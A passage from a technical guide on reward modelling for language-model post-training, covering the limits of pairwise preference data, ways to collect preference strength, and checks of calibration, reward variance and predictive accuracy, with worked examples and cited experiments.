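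Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO has the same effect on these two prompts, since both sets of rewards become −1, 0 and 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses the same two sets of rewards to argue against this step when rewards measure degrees of quality. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, training and validation rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. This is modest evidence because the test was a diagnostic run with a different reward evaluator from the main experiments. The test also measured success by rewards rather than win rates, which favors a method that keeps the gaps between rewards.

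## Decide whether to collect data on strength of preference

A developer can recover every preference probability perfectly and still misjudge how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake from an answer with removing dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every annotator chooses the corrected answer in both cases. If the share is 99% for both, Bradley–Terry gives both corrections a reward gap of 4.6, and more labels of the same kind won't separate them. Quantile rewards don't help either, because they give every prompt the same spread of rewards. The alternative is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is.

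### Two prompts, one set of comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only noiseless comparisons can always return the best available policy. An example with two prompts is enough to show why. Policy M gives correct medical advice but misspells a word in its answer to a history question. Policy S spells everything correctly but gives dangerous medical advice. The developer has to pick one, and the table shows two developers with different priorities.

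| | Reward gap, medical prompt | Reward gap, history prompt | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a health assistant | 100 | 0.2 | M |
| Developer of a spelling tutor | 0.2 | 100 | S |

Both developers prefer the correct advice on the medical prompt and the correct spelling on the history prompt, so their comparisons are identical, and collecting more would add no information. An algorithm given only comparisons must return the same policy to both, and that policy is wrong for one of them. If the algorithm chooses at random, one of the developers gets the worse policy at least half the time.

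Whitfill and Slocum assume a single set of preferences, the developer's, so nobody in this example disagrees about any response. The difficulty is therefore separate from the problem of combining different people's views.

### Why prompts compete with each other

A developer who could take the medical answer from M and the history answer from S would need to know only how the responses to each prompt rank. The relative importance of prompts matters when improving on one prompt limits improvement on another, as happens under a shared KL budget.

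Suppose a medical prompt and a spelling prompt are equally common. Each has a good and a bad response, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The true reward gap is 10 on the medical prompt and 1 on the spelling prompt, but annotators choose the good response equally often on both, so the fitted gaps are equal. With an average KL budget of 0.19, optimizing the fitted reward gives the good response 80% of the time on both prompts. Optimizing the true reward would give it 90.5% of the time on the medical prompt and 55.6% on the spelling prompt. Optimizing the fitted reward therefore achieves only 80% of the possible gain in true reward.

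If each prompt had its own divergence budget of 0.19, both rewards would lead to 80% on each prompt, and the prompts' relative importance would make no difference. With three or more responses to a prompt, the policy would still depend on the relative sizes of the gaps within that prompt. A fixed β doesn't remove the competition between prompts. The optimization splits into a separate problem for each prompt, but β applies the same penalty per unit of divergence to all of them, so the policy moves further on prompts with larger fitted gaps.

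Shared network parameters can create the same conflict, since an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with trade-offs between prompts, although wrong labels and overfitting can also raise the loss on individual comparisons.

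### An election in which the voters are queries

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses voting theory to show how bad the wrong trade-off can be. In its simplified model, pretraining provides a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and post-training determines which strategy is used for which query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy, or the same random mix, for many of them. This resembles an election with queries as voters and strategies as candidates. Noiseless comparisons give the ranking of strategies for each query, but not how much better one strategy is than another.

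For example, suppose a direct answer is worth 1 on the 80% of queries where it is correct and 0 on the rest. A careful answer is always correct but tedious, so it is worth 0.9. Direct answers win 80% of the comparisons, but their average value is 0.8, lower than the careful answers' 0.9. If careful answers were tedious enough to be worth only 0.5, the comparison results would be the same, but direct answers would have the higher average value.

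Zhao and colleagues prove that with m strategies, the best policy can be better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This holds for any algorithm and any pretrained model, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, provided that queries far outnumber the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw. The construction is easiest to follow for a model that can't distinguish any queries:

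1. Split the queries into k = √m equal groups. Group 1 ranks strategy 1 first, group 2 ranks strategy 2 first, and so on. Every group ranks the remaining strategies in the same fixed order.
2. Let the algorithm choose a probability for each strategy. At least one of the k favorites, say strategy i, gets a probability of at most 1/k.
3. Now set the values. For group i, strategy i is worth 1 and all others almost nothing. For every other group, each strategy is worth about 1/m, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

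With m strategies and k = √m, always using strategy i gives an average value of about 1/k + 1/m, while the learned policy gets at most about 2/m. For 100 strategies, the averages are 0.109 and at most 0.019, a factor of at least 5.7. For 10,000 strategies, the factor is at least 51. The values for each query sum to 1, so no query has unusually high stakes overall. For models that can distinguish some queries, Zhao and colleagues show that there are always groups the model can't reliably separate.

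The bound is a worst case. For every algorithm, there are user values that make it do badly, but users' actual values may not be among them. Zhao and colleagues suggest careful reasoning as a realistic example of a strategy that does well overall but loses many individual comparisons. On 50 reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and choose between two correct answers, one of which backtracked to recheck its steps. It usually preferred the answer without backtracking. Careful reasoning could therefore lose comparisons, but the test doesn't measure how much worse a model would do without it.

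### Random choices reveal sizes only if the noise is comparable

Both theorems assume noiseless comparisons. If annotators instead choose randomly, with probabilities given by a known link function, their choices identify the gaps, including their relative sizes on different prompts. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.2 means that annotators choose the better response 55% of the time, while a gap of 100 makes them practically unanimous. The comparisons would then easily distinguish the health assistant's developer from the spelling tutor's.

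Zhao and colleagues reply that knowing the form of the randomness may still not be enough. They consider annotators who choose a over b with probability u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is the value of a response. Even with unlimited data, this leaves a worst-case factor that grows roughly in proportion to m, which is faster than before. This is consistent with the earlier identification results, because the formula is Bradley–Terry with log u as the reward. The data therefore determine log u up to an additive constant for each prompt, and u up to a scale factor for each prompt. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same choices as 0.009 and 0.001. A developer who wants to maximize average u needs to know these scale factors.

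The spelling example raises a related problem. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the spread of annotators' noise differ between prompts:

η(a,b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/q),

where q is the noise scale for the prompt. As before, rescaling the rewards and the noise together changes nothing in the data, but each prompt can now have its own factor. A spelling correction with a gap of 0.05 and a noise scale of 0.01 gets 99.3% of the choices, and so does a medical correction with a gap of 50 and a noise scale of 10.

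Inferring importance from choice frequencies therefore requires annotators' errors, measured in units of importance, to be equally large on every prompt. This is hard to believe when annotators disagree because some of them miss a mistake. They may split almost evenly over a subtle error in a drug dosage but all agree about an obvious typo, even though the dosage error matters more. When they disagree because their tastes differ, the share who choose an answer measures how many people prefer it, but not how strongly. An answer with a joke wins the comparison if 60% of readers slightly prefer it, even if the other 40% find the joke deeply offensive.

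Choice frequencies also stop being informative once everyone agrees, as Khorasani and colleagues show with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator from each pair, kept the pairs on which the others agreed, and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed too. When the others' average rating was about 1.2, the held-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time. At average ratings of about 2.0 and 2.8, agreement was 100%, with around 2,000 votes in each group. Under Bradley–Terry, 100% agreement in that many votes is compatible with any reward gap above about 6, so the choices couldn't separate the two groups, although the annotators' ratings did.

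### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments of preference strength from five paid labelers, using prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH data and Chatbot Arena. Labelers picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In part of the data, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers reported that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

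If w is the stated amount for preferring a to b, the loss is

(r(a) − r(b) − w)².

The expected loss for a pair is lowest when the reward gap equals the average stated amount, with no link function involved. If the stated amounts reflect the true gaps, unlimited data determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Putting DPO's implicit reward into this loss gives cardinal DPO (CDPO).

On held-out pairs, CDPO predicted the stated amounts with 55.92% lower mean squared error than DPO trained on the choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that Bradley–Terry misses. But CDPO minimizes this error in training and DPO doesn't, so CDPO would probably have an advantage even if the amounts were random apart from their sign. Whitfill and Slocum also criticize Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes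 a logistic distribution for the noise on a given pair, not for the sizes of the gaps across a dataset.

Their most direct test used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which policy they preferred overall. Each method chose between the policies using the labelers' judgments on the individual prompts. In 401 trials, CDPO chose a policy that the labeler considered at least as good as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods chose different policies in 48 trials. The reported percentages imply that the labeler preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of these, preferred DPO's in 4 and was indifferent in 12. Stated amounts therefore helped predict how people make trade-offs between prompts.

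In a simulation with a reward model as the annotator, CDPO achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO. This is close to a best case for CDPO, because it received the exact reward gaps while DPO received only their signs. The signs had no noise, so DPO could not infer the sizes of the gaps from them.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human judgments. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of held-out pairs that each method's implicit reward ranked correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the importance and type of each improvement. Arena-Hard is an automated chat benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4.

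| Measure, in percent | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by judged importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Improvements in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

As hoped, CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, but both methods ranked pairs little better than chance. The results also varied a lot with the penalty strength. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval, which test knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by less than half a point. These results suggest that CDPO shifts priority from style to substance, but they are too unstable to show how large the benefit is.

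### Stated money values as a yardstick

Money has a clear advantage over a rating scale because it provides the common scale across prompts that a shared KL budget requires. Five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar for every prompt, but a rating of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1.

The amounts are less comparable across people. A richer labeler may pay more for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This makes sense if labelers see similar mixtures of prompts. If one labeler handled all the medical questions, dividing would remove part of the difference in importance between those questions and others, which the study set out to measure.

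The labelers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis from environmental economics to argue that stated and actual payments usually don't differ greatly. That may not hold for answers that labelers have no use for themselves. Someone without diabetes has little personal reason to pay for better advice about insulin, and bad advice may harm a third person. Asking labelers what the improvement is worth to the user who wrote the prompt would be better, although they would have to guess.

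Stated amounts don't reveal mistakes that labelers overlook, either. Each training item had one labeler, and on a small separate set, labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. A squared loss also gives a few very large amounts a lot of influence. The largest may mark the most important corrections or be careless entries, so a developer should check them by hand before capping them.

### Graded labels and learned thresholds

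Many datasets already contain a coarser measure of strength, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers have improvised several ways to use these labels. Some subtract a larger margin in the logistic loss when the preference is stronger, which widens the fitted gap. Others multiply the loss by the strength, which gives the pair more weight but doesn't change its best gap. Others treat the labels as probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which sets the target gaps at 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9. All three methods require the developer to choose numbers in advance.

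Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the numbers by ordinal regression. In their model, an annotator perceives the reward gap with logistic noise and reports the interval into which it falls. The boundaries between intervals are thresholds, which training adjusts together with the reward. The probability of a label at or below a given level is

σ(ζ − (r(a) − r(b))),

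where ζ is the level's upper threshold. The probability of a single label is the difference between two such terms, and its negative logarithm is the loss.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the true gap is 1. Annotators then say "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and "about equal" 20%, and they prefer the other response in the remaining 18%.

The model partly answers the spelling objection. If every annotator calls the spelling correction "slightly better", the best gap for that pair is 1, the middle of the interval, whereas unanimous ungraded choices would push the gap to infinity. The best gap is still infinite if every annotator calls the medical correction "much better", because the top interval has no upper end. Graded labels can therefore keep trivial improvements from looking important, but they can't separate a serious error from a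 fatal one. The method also assumes that "slightly better" means the same amount on every prompt, but annotators who grade relative to what a prompt usually involves may call a spelling correction "much better" in a proofreading task.

Training can also inflate the scale of the reward. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training label in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds. The size of the penalty affects the reward scale, so a developer should set β with a KL budget afterwards.

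They trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which both have seven levels from −3 to 3. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench. It compares their best version, which has thresholds symmetric around zero, with the best of the three improvised methods in each row. Choosing the best method in each row somewhat favors the improvised methods.

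| Training data and model | Best improvised method | Learned symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 8B | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 73.0 | 76.4 |

With a second benchmark, RM-Bench, learned symmetric thresholds had the highest average in 7 of 12 settings, so they are a reasonable default but not clearly the best. They have a larger advantage in predicting the labels themselves. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the Llama model with these thresholds predicted the exact level for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Fitting thresholds afterwards to a reward model trained with one of the improvised methods gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

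Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Part of this 87% reduction may reflect only a smaller reward scale, since the penalty shrinks right and wrong gaps alike. Dividing each average by that model's typical gap would show whether this is so. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

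### Evidence that plain choices may be enough

Other experiments suggest modest benefits from stated strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps, using only the order of the strengths. It can rank comparisons separately for each annotator, so one person's "clear" preference needn't mean the same as another's. On the MultiPref dataset, using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ranking comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Response times, which can indicate strength because people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong, didn't help.

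Annotator agreement is a choice frequency, which the spelling example showed to be an unreliable measure. It still did better on this benchmark than the measure meant to replace it. But RewardBench 2 counts correct rankings without giving important ones more weight, so it can't show whether a policy makes the right trade-offs between prompts.

Khorasani and colleagues did train policies. They added a fixed margin for each strength level to DPO. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this had a win rate of 54.8% against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. With a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 50.6%. A version that also corrected for response length and learned a noise scale for each prompt had a win rate of 65.3% with the larger model. Without the learned scale, the win rate was 56.6%, so the scale seems to matter more than the margins. Each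 result comes from a single training run.

However, the learned scale may not measure annotator noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove, for their model, that a single comparison between two different responses is not enough to determine a prompt's noise scale, even if the margin for each strength label is known. Several comparisons are sometimes enough, for example when the same pair appears with two different strength labels. After ties are removed, 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts have only one pair, and just 12 prompts meet the condition for separating noise from importance, so their method can only estimate the scale from similarities between prompts.

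A developer who already has graded labels can use them with little extra work. Collecting new data on strength is most worthwhile when a few prompts have much higher stakes than the rest and all of them share a KL budget. Even then, developers don't have to measure strength for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that limits the worst-case loss to a constant factor, using a number of value judgments that grows only as the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or say how strong particular preferences are. For a health assistant, annotators could make ordinary comparisons for most answers and separately estimate the harm of each dangerous one.

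## Check what a fitted reward model has learned

Choosing a suitable loss doesn't guarantee a suitable reward. Finite data can distort reward gaps that the loss would recover in theory, and annotators may not follow the assumed link. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. The first needs only held-out comparisons, and the last needs trained policies.

In the following example, two prompts each have two responses, which the reference policy produces equally often. Annotators follow Bradley–Terry and choose the better response 60% of the time on the first prompt and 90% on the second. The table compares four reward models, each used to produce a policy with an average KL budget of 0.19. The last two columns show how often that policy gives the better response to each prompt and what share of the possible gain in true reward it achieves.

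| Reward model | Reward gaps | Predicted probabilities | Expected accuracy | Log loss | Better response | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.41, 2.20 | 60%, 90% | 75% | 0.50 | 60%, 90% | 100% |
| Tripled | 1.22, 6.59 | 77%, 99.9% | 75% | 0.70 | 60%, 90% | 100% |
| Curved | 1.20, 1.40 | 77%, 80% | 75% | 0.55 | 78%, 82% | 88% |
| Constant | 1.10, 1.10 | 75%, 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 80%, 80% | 85% |

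### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher reward, so it detects only pairs ranked in the wrong order. All four models rank both pairs correctly, so each has an expected accuracy of 75%, the average of 60% and 90%.

No reward model can do better on these prompts, because the annotators disagree. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree only 67% of the time. An accuracy of 75% can therefore be the best possible on one dataset and poor on another.

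Accuracy also depends on where the responses come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model only on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was supposed to train. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on responses from the reference policy.

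### Log loss and calibration

Unlike accuracy, the log loss depends on the probabilities that the reward gaps imply under the assumed link. The tripled model's loss of 0.70 is slightly worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. Yet under a KL budget, the tripled model does no harm, because β triples too. At a fixed β of 1, its overconfidence cuts the gain in the true objective from 0.27 to 0.18.

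The curved model has a much lower log loss than the tripled one but produces a worse policy. A developer can tell these two faults apart by multiplying all reward gaps by the single number that minimizes log loss on held-out comparisons. The best multiplier for the tripled model is 1/3, which lowers its loss to 0.50, while the best multiplier for the curved model lowers its loss only from 0.552 to 0.550. If a multiplier removes the poor calibration, the problem is one of scale, and adjusting β can correct it too.

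A reliability diagram groups comparisons by the predicted probability that the first response is chosen, then plots how often it was chosen in each group. The expected calibration error is the average distance between the predicted and observed values, weighted by group size. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the necessary precaution of entering every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. If the chosen response always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every group.

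The calibration error is 13.5 percentage points for the tripled model and 13.3 for the curved one, so it doesn't distinguish them either. They differ in the diagram, where the tripled model's predictions are too extreme on both prompts, while the curved model's are too extreme on the first and too cautious on the second.

Using the wrong link can also bend the diagram. If annotators follow the normal link, a model with correct reward gaps of 1 and 2 predicts 73% and 88% under σ, while the observed shares are 84% and 98%.

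### What one label per pair can't show

The constant model has no calibration error. Both prompts fall into the same group, where the model predicts 75% and annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, so the errors of 15 percentage points on each prompt cancel out. The model's log loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the correct model, but a developer who sees only the 0.56 doesn't know that 0.50 was possible.

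Only repeated annotation can distinguish the two prompts, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that most preference datasets have too little of it. The paper instead used about 110,000 annotations from an AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Calibration measured against these labels reflects the AI model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

Estimating the average error takes only two labels per pair, however. Let y₁ and y₂ be the choices of two independent annotators, equal to 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, and let p be the predicted probability of a 1. Because the choices are independent,

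E[(y₁ − p)·(y₂ − p)] = (η − p)².

Averaging this product over many pairs gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities without grouping. For the constant model it is 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.006.

Developers sometimes discard information in repeated labels by keeping only the majority vote. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, a majority of three annotators prefers it 78% of the time, so the logistic loss recovers a reward gap of 1.29 instead of 0.85.

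*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a form of calibration that needs no link. It uses several reward functions, and the share that rank a above b should match the share of annotators who do. If each function reproduces the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, k functions can achieve a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k), or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points for 25 functions. The method recovers the split among annotators, but not the size of a reward gap.

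### Published measurements of calibration

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. The general language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7 percentage points. Two reward models of the same size had accuracies of 81.0% and 90.9%, with calibration errors of 10.6 and 5.2 points.

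*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. It converted the four rewards into probabilities proportional to exp(r), which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. This correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, perhaps because a tiny error can make such a response completely wrong.

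Both studies measure calibration against correct answers rather than the split among annotators. In the blue-sky example, a benchmark might treat A as certainly better than B, so a reward model that correctly predicts that 62% of annotators prefer A would look underconfident. Thies and colleagues also leave open how miscalibration affects a trained policy.

*RewardUQ* compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and initialization affected accuracy and calibration more than the choice of method did. Most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

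*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects overconfident reward models after training. It uses half of each dataset to replace the predicted probabilities in each group with the observed share. This can repair the probabilities, but it leaves the reward unchanged. With the new probabilities, the implied reward gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C may not equal the gap from A to C. The single multiplier is better for a developer who needs a reward for optimization.

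### Additivity on triples

The gaps between a fitted model's rewards always add up, so a test of the link must use the annotators' choices instead. The developer collects many labels on each pair of three responses, a, b and c, to one prompt, then applies the inverse link to each observed share. If the link is correct, the gap between a and c should equal the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. In the earlier example, where the annotators followed the normal link, the logistic inverse gave a difference of 0.42 between the two.

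Detecting that mismatch in a single triple takes about 1,300 labels on each pair. A test can spread the labels over many triples instead, but log-odds estimated from a few labels per pair are biased and can be infinite.

If additivity fails, the link is wrong or no single reward explains the choices. But additivity can hold even when the link varies between prompts. If annotators are noisier on one prompt than on another, the gaps still add up within each prompt, but their units differ between prompts.

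Thies and colleagues provide indirect evidence of such a failure. On two real ranking datasets, they trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, and the classifiers' probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration became poor when they converted the same probabilities into one score per item, as one would expect if the pairwise log-odds didn't add up.

### Larger gaps should mean larger majorities

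The next check works with any link, as long as all pairs share the same one. The developer sorts held-out comparisons by fitted gap and checks whether a larger share of annotators choose the higher-reward response as the gap grows. This detects a reward that gives a minor difference a larger gap than a major one. It can't detect a wrong scale or curvature that leaves the gaps in the right order. For example, the curved model passes on our two prompts because 1.40 is larger than 1.20.

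Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models do poorly here. Their two datasets had three to five annotators per pair. Even with slight preferences excluded, annotators favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Vague prompts or matters of taste, such as length and complexity, influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

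A reward model was trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined quality scores. The average gap between its rewards for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better response and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on this reward would favor a divisive response almost as strongly as one that everybody likes.

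They also trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref. The model trained on majority votes gave its favored response an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed and 66% when most of them called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. Some of the excess over 50% on ties is unavoidable because the favored response always has a probability of at least 50%.

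Some prompts allow a similar check without annotators. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

### The spread of rewards within a prompt

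A reward can pass all these checks and still train a policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. In the simplest model of training, each response has its own adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Without a KL penalty, training changes the score of response a at the rate

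π(a)·(r(a) − E_π[r]).

If all common responses have nearly the average reward, their scores hardly change. The score of a rare response with a high reward also changes slowly at first, because π(a) is small.

Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound for language models trained with exact gradients and very small steps. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

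V^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is therefore ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, with or without a KL penalty. The main step of the proof shows that low variance keeps both the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

For the simplest model, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost entirely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate reward scores one good response far above the rest and reverses the order of all the others. With N responses, it ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly.

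Variance is informative only when rewards are on a common scale. The tripled model has nine times the variance of the correct one but separates responses no better. Razin and colleagues therefore normalized all rewards before comparing them. They report that multiplying the rewards didn't change their findings in preliminary tests, and warn that multiplication amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

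The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback. A sixth, "flattened" reward kept the true reward's order exactly but separated the responses less. The table shows three of the trained models, the flattened reward and the true one.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
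|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each reward to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the policy-gradient algorithm RLOO. Training on the flattened reward raised the model's true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner than the true reward did, and the model's true reward sometimes fell.

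After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the model with the highest variance had the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

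The variance can also collapse during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy whose best response has a reward of 1 but is rare, while a more common response has a reward of 0.8 and all others have −1. Training first shifts nearly all the probability to the 0.8 response, so rewards barely vary and progress stalls. Wrongly giving that response a reward of −1 avoids the delay. Correct reward gaps therefore lead to the best policy if optimization runs long enough, but incorrect ones can sometimes get there faster.

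They found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. Yamashita and colleagues, however, found that partial credit was essential for FizzBuzz programs. Which reward works better depends on what the initial policy can do.

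### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy predicts results well when the developer uses only the order of the rewards. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to build training data for DPO. Each model's highest-ranked response out of 16 was labeled chosen, and a lower-ranked one rejected. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of about 0.77. This design also gave the policy no information about the size of the reward gaps between responses.

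A reward model's score predicts policy quality less well when reinforcement learning uses the reward directly. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO and 17 reward models. Very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on a different kind of prompt.

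How well the benchmark matches the task also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO training with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on a cultural-awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and it was negative for some language models. They then stopped counting a ranking error when every rejected response had a reward below the policy's average, because training wouldn't make such responses more likely. With this change, accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but still weakly.

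*R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and policy quality for reward models that write out their reasons before judging. The correlation with policy quality was 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasons. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would make any correlation with accuracy hard to see.

### Compare policies at the same divergence

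The most direct check is to train a policy with each candidate reward at several penalty strengths and plot an independent judge's score against the divergence from the reference policy. The correct and tripled models would produce the same curve, and the curved model would produce a lower one. This check catches any fault that affects the policy, but it doesn't identify the cause, and its results are only as reliable as the judge's scores.

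Comparing policies at one fixed β confounds the quality of a reward with its scale. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main PPO runs, so differences in scale may explain part of the weak relationship they found.

Comparing reward models after equal amounts of training can also mislead. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, though some took longer to get there. A developer with little compute and one who must keep KL divergence low could therefore reasonably choose different reward models from the same experiments.
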